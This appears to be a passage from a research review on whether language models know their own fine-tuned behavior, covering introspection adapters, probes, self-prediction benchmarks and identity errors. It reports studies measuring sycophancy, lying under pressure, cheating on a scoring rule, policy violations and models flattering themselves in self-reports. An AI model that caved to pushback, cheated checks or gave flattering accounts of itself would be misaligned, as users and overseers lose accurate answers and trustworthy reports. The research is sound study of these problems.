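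The adapters had learned these phrases in training, but the unaltered models had not. A model that guessed at random and happened to use one accepted phrase in 39% of its answers would score 13%. The low score is therefore poor evidence that the models were wrong about themselves more often than chance, because it mostly doesn't distinguish a mistaken model from one that used the wrong words.

The most common answer was evidently "unchanged," since always giving the most common answer scored 64.6% whether there were three possible answers or five. A model with a completely outdated self-model would say "unchanged" for every category and still be right almost two-thirds of the time.

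Macro-F1 penalizes always answering "unchanged". For each of the three answers, it combines the share of true cases a method found with the share of its claims that were correct, then averages the three results. Always answering "unchanged" scores 78.5 for that answer and 0 for the other two, an average of 26.2. The standard adapter scored 60.7, so it recognized many of the real shifts.

The probe scored 61.4, about as good as a model trained to describe itself. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results alone don't show a clear practical advantage for introspection adapters.

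All these differences rest on little data. The test used 12 Qwen models and nine familiar categories, or 108 combinations, so the best adapter's eight-point lead over always answering "unchanged" amounts to about nine combinations. On Gemma, the same adapter beat that strategy by 60.6% to 53.7% in familiar categories, but only by 51.9% to 51.0% in new ones.

Unlike a probe, an adapter can write a report. Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to describe each change in 200 to 300 words, and a judge compared the results with ten reference reports. Both adapters did much better than unaltered models in every test. Some of this improvement could come from learning what such reports usually contain, such as a statement that the model still refuses most direct requests for malware. Scoring one typical report against every model would show how much.

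### Why the original model helps

The adapter in the last row of the table gets information that a standard one doesn't. In a fine-tuned model with an adapter, each altered layer adds two results, *Wx* from the original weights and *BAx* from fine-tuning. If one entry in the sum is 5.2, the sum alone can't show whether the original weights produced all of it or produced 5.0 and fine-tuning added the other 0.2.

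A standard introspection adapter receives only the layer's input, *x*, and adds its output to the layer's. Yoshida and colleagues designed an adapter that receives the layer's original output, *Wx*, and the change to it, *BAx*, separately. It rescales each first so that a small change isn't lost beside a much larger original output. The comparator in theories of paralysis likewise needs two separate signals.

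To test whether the adapter needed the original result and the change as separate inputs, the researchers retrained it with different inputs. On new models and new categories, with all five answers allowed, macro-F1 was 32.5 with both inputs kept separate, 18.4 with only the original result, 17.4 with only the change and 17.5 with their sum. The change alone was therefore not enough, perhaps because the effect of adding 0.2 depends on the original value.

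The method helped mostly on unfamiliar categories. On familiar categories with three possible answers, the version that received the sum had the higher macro-F1, 65.3 against 57.9. The method also needs the fine-tuning to be in a separate adapter, so it won't work once a developer has merged the adapter into the original weights. It doesn't fully compare the fine-tuned model with the original either, because by the later layers *x* already reflects the changes made in earlier ones, and *Wx* is no longer what the original model would have computed.

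### A separate adapter for each model

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* trains a separate adapter for each model, rather than a shared one, using the data that changed the model. The researchers record the model's activations on prompts from that data and on ordinary prompts, and take the average difference as the direction of the learned behavior. They then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. Another term in the training objective discourages the model from acting out the behavior, such as answering in French instead of saying that it switches to French.

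The average success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for Shenoy's adapter on the same eight models, and false reports fell from 59% of answers to 29%. When human raters checked a sample of the judge's decisions, the reduction looked smaller, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. The success rate is lenient because a question counts as a success if any of five answers is right, so a model that was right one time in five would succeed on 67% of questions.

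Since the method uses the training data, the reports might only summarize that data. The researchers tested this by saving five versions of one model as it learned to switch to French. All five versions had adapters based on the same data, but the reports' success rate was at most 0.08 for the two versions that had barely learned the behavior and above 0.50 for the three that had learned it. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned. They also sometimes went beyond the training examples. For instance, a model trained on wrong trivia answers generated the report, "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true."

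### The model's own knowledge or an instrument's reading

When a model with an introspection adapter reports that it plays down fire risks, it may be expressing something it already had the means to report, or the adapter may be acting as an instrument that measures the model from within. The difference matters for changes that nobody foresaw, because an instrument is reliable only for the kinds of change its makers calibrated it on, while a model with knowledge of its own behavior should be able to describe new kinds too.

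Some methods are clearly instruments outside the model they examine. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trains a language model to read another network's weights and answer questions about them, though so far only for networks with about 2,000 weights. A probe is also an outside instrument. An introspection adapter is harder to classify because it becomes part of the model it reports on.

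Goel and colleagues point out that information about a change in a model's weights is internal to the model by construction. They are right about where the information comes from, but this doesn't show that the model itself is reading it. A thermometer's reading also comes from the patient's body, even if the patient doesn't feel feverish.

The best evidence that a fine-tuned model knows what it has learned is how little an adapter needs to add. When Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single fixed list of numbers, added at one layer of Qwen3-14B, correct reports became 2.38 times as common. The list was the same for every model, so it could neither contain nor compute what any particular model had learned. The fine-tuned model itself must have supplied the content of the extra correct reports. However, if the starting rate was below 10%, as in the experiment on model size,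 the new rate was still below 24%.

The researchers also looked inside a model that had learned to add a safety warning to every sentence. When it answered questions about itself, words about hazards and protective gear were prominent in its middle layers but faded before the final ones. With an adapter, the words lasted through the final layers and appeared in the answer. The model may therefore have information about its habit that it doesn't normally report. But the words could instead be preparation for giving a warning, since a model with this habit would have them ready whenever it wrote anything.

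Adapters on a single layer worked best around the middle of the network and less well in later layers. This fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that models couldn't describe preferences stored in late layers.

Other results look more like those of a badly calibrated instrument. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* reports that the success rate of Shenoy's adapter fell from 1.00 to 0.10 when researchers used different fine-tuning settings to teach a model to insert French phrases. The adapter that recognized quantization similarly failed on methods it hadn't been trained on. Some self-reports describe behaviors from the training examples, which also suggests that the adapter has learned a list of likely answers.

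*Can LLMs Introspect?* explains why accuracy alone can't show whether a model is introspecting. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold might be right every time without representing anything about the model's own state. The paper's experiments avoid models fine-tuned to report on themselves, because fine-tuning may give a model a new mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability.

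Shenoy and colleagues believe that their adapter brings out an ability the model already has, but they don't claim that the result is introspection in the strict sense of privileged access. From the evidence, the model seems to supply much of the content, while the adapter makes it answer and influences which behaviors it is likely to name. The adapter doesn't repair the model's self-model, since the model goes back to its old answers as soon as a developer removes the adapter. By contrast, one stroke patient was still aware of her paralysis weeks after watching a video of herself.

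A better test would compare the parts of the network that produce a behavior with the parts that produce the report, as Atkinson and colleagues did. Yoshida and colleagues examined only the parts that produce the report. They took ten pairs of models, each with one model safer than the original and one riskier, and swapped activations within each pair just before the word "safer" or "riskier." The answer changed most when they swapped the output of the original weights in late layers, and less when they swapped the introspection adapter's own output. This suggests that the original weights play a large part in choosing the word. But those late layers also receive the adapter's effects from earlier layers, so the result can't show whether the original weights or the adapter first detected the change in behavior.

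## Released models asked to predict their own behavior

Most people who use a chatbot can only ask it how it would behave, because they have no earlier version to compare it with and no introspection adapter to add. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's answers describe that model in particular or just AI assistants in general.

The study tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each frontier model was run both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries. Nine evaluations measured behaviors such as demographic bias, cheating on a scoring rule, lying under pressure and breaking company policy.

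### Predicting when a model will give in

One evaluation tests whether a model can predict its own sycophancy, measured here as how often it abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The researchers measured this rate for each school or university subject, then asked the model to predict the rates. Suppose a model gives in 40% of the time on law questions and 10% of the time on algebra. A useful prediction would be higher for law than for algebra, even if both numbers were somewhat wrong. The score is therefore the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects.

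Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time on every subject. Because the prediction never varied, the researchers counted its correlation with Llama's behavior as zero. When Llama saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behavior at 0.20. The average rate at which other models gave in correlated more strongly with Llama's behavior, at 0.37.

### Answers that fit other models just as well

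The table shows the average correlations with a model's measured behavior across all models and evaluations.

| Information given | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so the general question is about as good, not necessarily better.

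The 0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors and gives the group an advantage over any single model. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior, so there was still almost no sign of self-knowledge.

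Showing models their own past behavior didn't reveal any either. When the models were given a record of how they had behaved in other conditions, their predictions reached 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's reached 0.28 with the same records.

These results would be unsurprising if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing particular for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behavior is specific to one model:

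model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's behavior and the other models' average behavior, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was about 0.04 for general knowledge, since models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 in tests of whether agents follow policy.

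In the two policy tests, models predicted their own behavior better when asked about themselves than when asked about agents in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior about as well (0.24 and 0.21). The models may have thought harder about the situation when the question was about "you", without drawing on anything specific to themselves.

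One result gives slightly more support for self-knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for how other models behave, predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with the model's own behavior at 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). The correlation could come from a little self-knowledge, or the predictions may draw on something in the questions that the other models' average behavior doesn't reflect.

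Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, the correlations for frontier models' self-reports were only 0.02 higher than those for smaller models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Across all twelve entries, models that scored higher on general knowledge tended to describe themselves better (a correlation of 0.48), but this wasn't statistically significant, and three of the models appear twice.

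### A favorable bias

Models gave different estimates for themselves than for a typical AI agent. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points below a typical agent's. The difference was 9 points when they were shown the exact questions. Models gave higher estimates for themselves when asked how many answers they would get right, so they weren't simply lowering every number about themselves.

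Part of this bias may come from how models interpret the question. In a follow-up experiment with the six smaller models, 72% of the individual self-predictions made from a description were exactly zero. A model may state a policy ("I would not") when asked how often "you" would give in, but estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. The stated policy can be a sincere account of what the model's training favors and still be a poor forecast.

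A favorable bias also makes an outdated self-model harder to recognize, as it did in patients with frontotemporal dementia. If training makes a model more harmful, a flattering self-description and an outdated one will both understate the harm. Asking a model about AI agents in general removes much of the bias, but the answer won't reveal a change in that model.

### A benchmark of self-prediction

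*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behavior. In one task, a model predicts whether a change to a prompt would change its answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a math problem. After the researchers added a misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

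Accuracy alone can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure self-modeling skill, which is accuracy minus the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147.

They describe this as far from the maximum of 1, but a score near 1 is impossible on most of the tasks. In the example above, even a perfect model would beat the simple rule by only 0.05.

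The average also depends heavily on two free-text tasks, on which the benchmark gives the simple rule a score of zero. One asks the model to predict its whole answer, and the other asks it to write an edit that would change its answer. The editing task may require little self-knowledge. One model changed "first" to "second" in a question about an exhibition, which would change almost any model's answer.

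The published scores for three models that the researchers went on to train make it possible to leave these two tasks out.

| Model | All nine tasks | Without the two free-text tasks | Without them, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | −0.007 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 0.108 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.080 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

On the other seven tasks, the untrained models averaged slightly worse than the simple rule, partly because the benchmark counts answers in the wrong format as wrong. Reward training on all the tasks brought the three models only level with the rule, though they improved on some individual tasks, such as choosing which of three edits would affect them most.

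The researchers also trained models to predict how likely an edit was to change an answer, then had them predict each other's behavior. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. In another pair, Qwen and gpt-oss-20b each predicted its own behavior better than the other did (0.129 against 0.067 for Qwen's behavior, and 0.125 against 0.085 for gpt-oss-20b's). Some models may therefore have an advantage in predicting themselves, but a more capable model can still predict them better.

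### Whether a self-description can recreate its author

If a model's description of itself is detailed and accurate, another model might be able to follow it and make the same choices. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested this with ten models in *The Quine Test*. (A quine is a computer program that prints its own code.) Each model wrote a description of itself and chose between two options on 110 questions, such as whether a headline should use a round number or the exact figure. The researchers put each description in other models' prompts and gave them the same questions.

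Similarity scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two models choose each option equally often on every question. A model scored 0.979 against a second run of itself, and different models scored about 0.89 against each other. The table shows how various texts changed another model's similarity to the author.

| Text in the other model's prompt | Change in similarity |
|---|---|
| The author's 500-word self-description | −0.018 |
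| Unrelated prose of about the same length | −0.010 |
| The author's answers to the 110 questions | +0.097 |
| A written policy that the author was following | +0.198 |
| The author's self-description while following that policy | +0.185 |

The last three rows come from a group of three models. The policy rows had more room for improvement because the policies made the authors' choices unusual. The table still shows that models can follow a description, since the answer list and the policies worked. Ordinary self-descriptions didn't work, and lengthening them to as much as about 2,000 words didn't help.

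Babu and colleagues accept that a description can fail this test without being false. For example, a model may truthfully write that it values accuracy without mentioning round numbers in headlines. Descriptions based on the author's recorded choices also failed, which suggests that such short summaries leave out too much, however well the writer knows the subject.

The policy experiment comes closer to testing whether a model's self-report changes when its behavior does. The policies changed the models' choices considerably, and the models' self-descriptions changed enough for other models to reproduce the new choices from them. But each model had the policy in its prompt while it wrote its self-description, so it could simply restate the policy, whereas a fine-tuned model has no such text to copy.

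Reading a self-description also made the model that wrote it less similar to its usual self, lowering the similarity from 0.979 to 0.918. An essay about ocean currents lowered it only to 0.954. Another model's self-description lowered it to 0.926, so the effect doesn't depend on the description being the model's own. This is a reason to measure self-reports and behavior in separate conversations when comparing them.

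### Models that give the wrong name

A model giving its predecessor's name may not be clear evidence of an outdated self-model, because models also give the names of other developers' models. *who do llms self identify as* found that models gave the wrong name in about 8% of answers to short questions, most often ChatGPT or Claude. For example, an OpenAI model told a French speaker to call it Google Assistant. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, models that named the wrong developer mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

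Most of these errors can't be outdated self-descriptions, since an OpenAI model was never Google Assistant. The models may have learned the names from chatbot conversations in their training data. An error about the version could more plausibly be outdated. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked four reasoning models who they were. They named the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials but never the exact model. They may never have had an accurate answer, since much of a model's training text predates its release and may not mention the new name.

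A model that contradicts its advertised name is sometimes right. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models by their one-word answers and found four online services whose answers didn't match the advertised model. One claimed to offer Llama 4 Maverick, but the model's answers, the way it split up text and its description of itself all pointed to Google's Gemma 4.

The name a model gives itself is also weak evidence of what it knows about its behavior. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which model had written various texts, and only four ever named themselves. A model could know its exact version number and still fail to recognize its own writing or predict when it will give in to a user.

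### Training a model on its own record

Most of these studies measure only a model's current self-report and behavior, so they can't distinguish an outdated self-description from one that was never accurate.

Blandfort and Pawar took measurements before and after training Llama-3.3-70B and three other models on records of the models' own answers to yes-or-no questions about attitudes and behavior. In each training example, the model saw several questions and had to predict how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was its measured rate, such as 83.

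They then tested the models on 40 new categories of question. For each category, they calculated how much more often a model endorsed a behavior when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". If the rates were 70% and 40%, the gap was 0.30. The table shows the correlation between the models' predictions and these gaps.

| Model | Before training: own behavior | After training: new behavior | After training: old behavior | Change in the gap |
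|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Training made all four models better at predicting their own behavior, but it also changed that behavior. Qwen had learned the record of its old behavior almost perfectly, and its predictions fit that behavior better than its new behavior.

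Blandfort and Pawar give Llama, whose behavior changed most, as their example of a model that partly describes its former self. But in their table, Llama's predictions correlate better with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74). The two figures may have been switched, since the researchers note that they measured Llama's new behavior on fewer questions, which should lower that correlation. Based on the table as published, Qwen is the safer example.

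As with the invented shoppers, these correlations can't show how much of the change a model reports. If training raised a model's gap by 0.20 in every category, a perfect description of its old behavior would still correlate perfectly with its new behavior.

Training can also improve a model's predictions of its own behavior by making it behave more like other models. After training, Gemma's self-reports on the demographic bias test improved by 0.41 on the correlation scale. But the other models' average behavior also became a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12, so about 0.29 of the improvement might be self-knowledge. The gains didn't spread consistently to other evaluations.

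An obvious remedy is to measure the trained model's behavior and train again. Blandfort and Pawar describe a procedure in which each round starts from the original model and trains it on a record of the latest version's behavior. The procedure succeeds if it reaches a fixed point, where the trained model's behavior matches its record. They report only one round, so the cases below are invented. In each case, the rate the model reports is exactly the rate in its record. The original model answers "yes" 60% of the time, and the first round raises this to 70%.

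| Round | Case A: reported, actual | Case B: reported, actual | Case C: reported, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 70% | 60%, 70% | 60%, 70% |
| 2 | 70%, 75% | 70%, 60% | 70%, 55% |
| 3 | 75%, 77.5% | 60%, 70% | 55%, 77.5% |

In case A, raising the rate in the record by 10 points raises the trained model's actual rate by 5. The error halves each round, and the report and behavior converge at 80%. In case B, the same increase lowers the actual rate by 10 points, so the error stays at 10 points. In case C, it lowers the actual rate by 15 points, and the error grows. In this simple setup, the report and behavior converge only if a one-point change in the record changes behavior by less than one point.

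Gemma's behavior changed so little that it was nearly at a fixed point after one round. DeepSeek's changed even less, yet its predictions were less accurate and fit its old and new behavior about equally well. DeepSeek's remaining errors come mostly from not having fully learned the record, which new records alone wouldn't fix.

Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to predict how likely an edit was to change its answer, and tried updating the record during training. On their benchmark, the model reached a skill of 0.039 with updates and 0.037 without them. Longer training without updates reached 0.070. They think the model's behavior changed too little for the updates to matter. This is reassuring for similarly light training, but not for a model that changes as much as Llama-3.3-70B did.

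How well a model predicts its own behavior may also depend on the kind of question. Blandfort and Pawar also used Binder and colleagues' method to train models to predict single answers. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports on the behavioral evaluations barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

They suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain much of the information needed to predict its answer, so training only has to teach the model to report it. The model can't get from a single prompt how often it behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations, so it has to memorize that rate. This would explain why GPT-4o's predictions of single answers partly followed a change in its behavior, whereas Qwen's predicted rates fit its old behavior better than its new behavior.

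The explanation is still a hypothesis, but Blandfort and Pawar propose a simple test. Researchers would ask a model to predict its answer to each question separately, average the predictions, and compare that average with the rate the model predicts when it sees all the questions at once. If the hypothesis is right, the average should be more accurate. It should also be less likely to go out of date when the model is altered, because the altered model would work out each prediction afresh.
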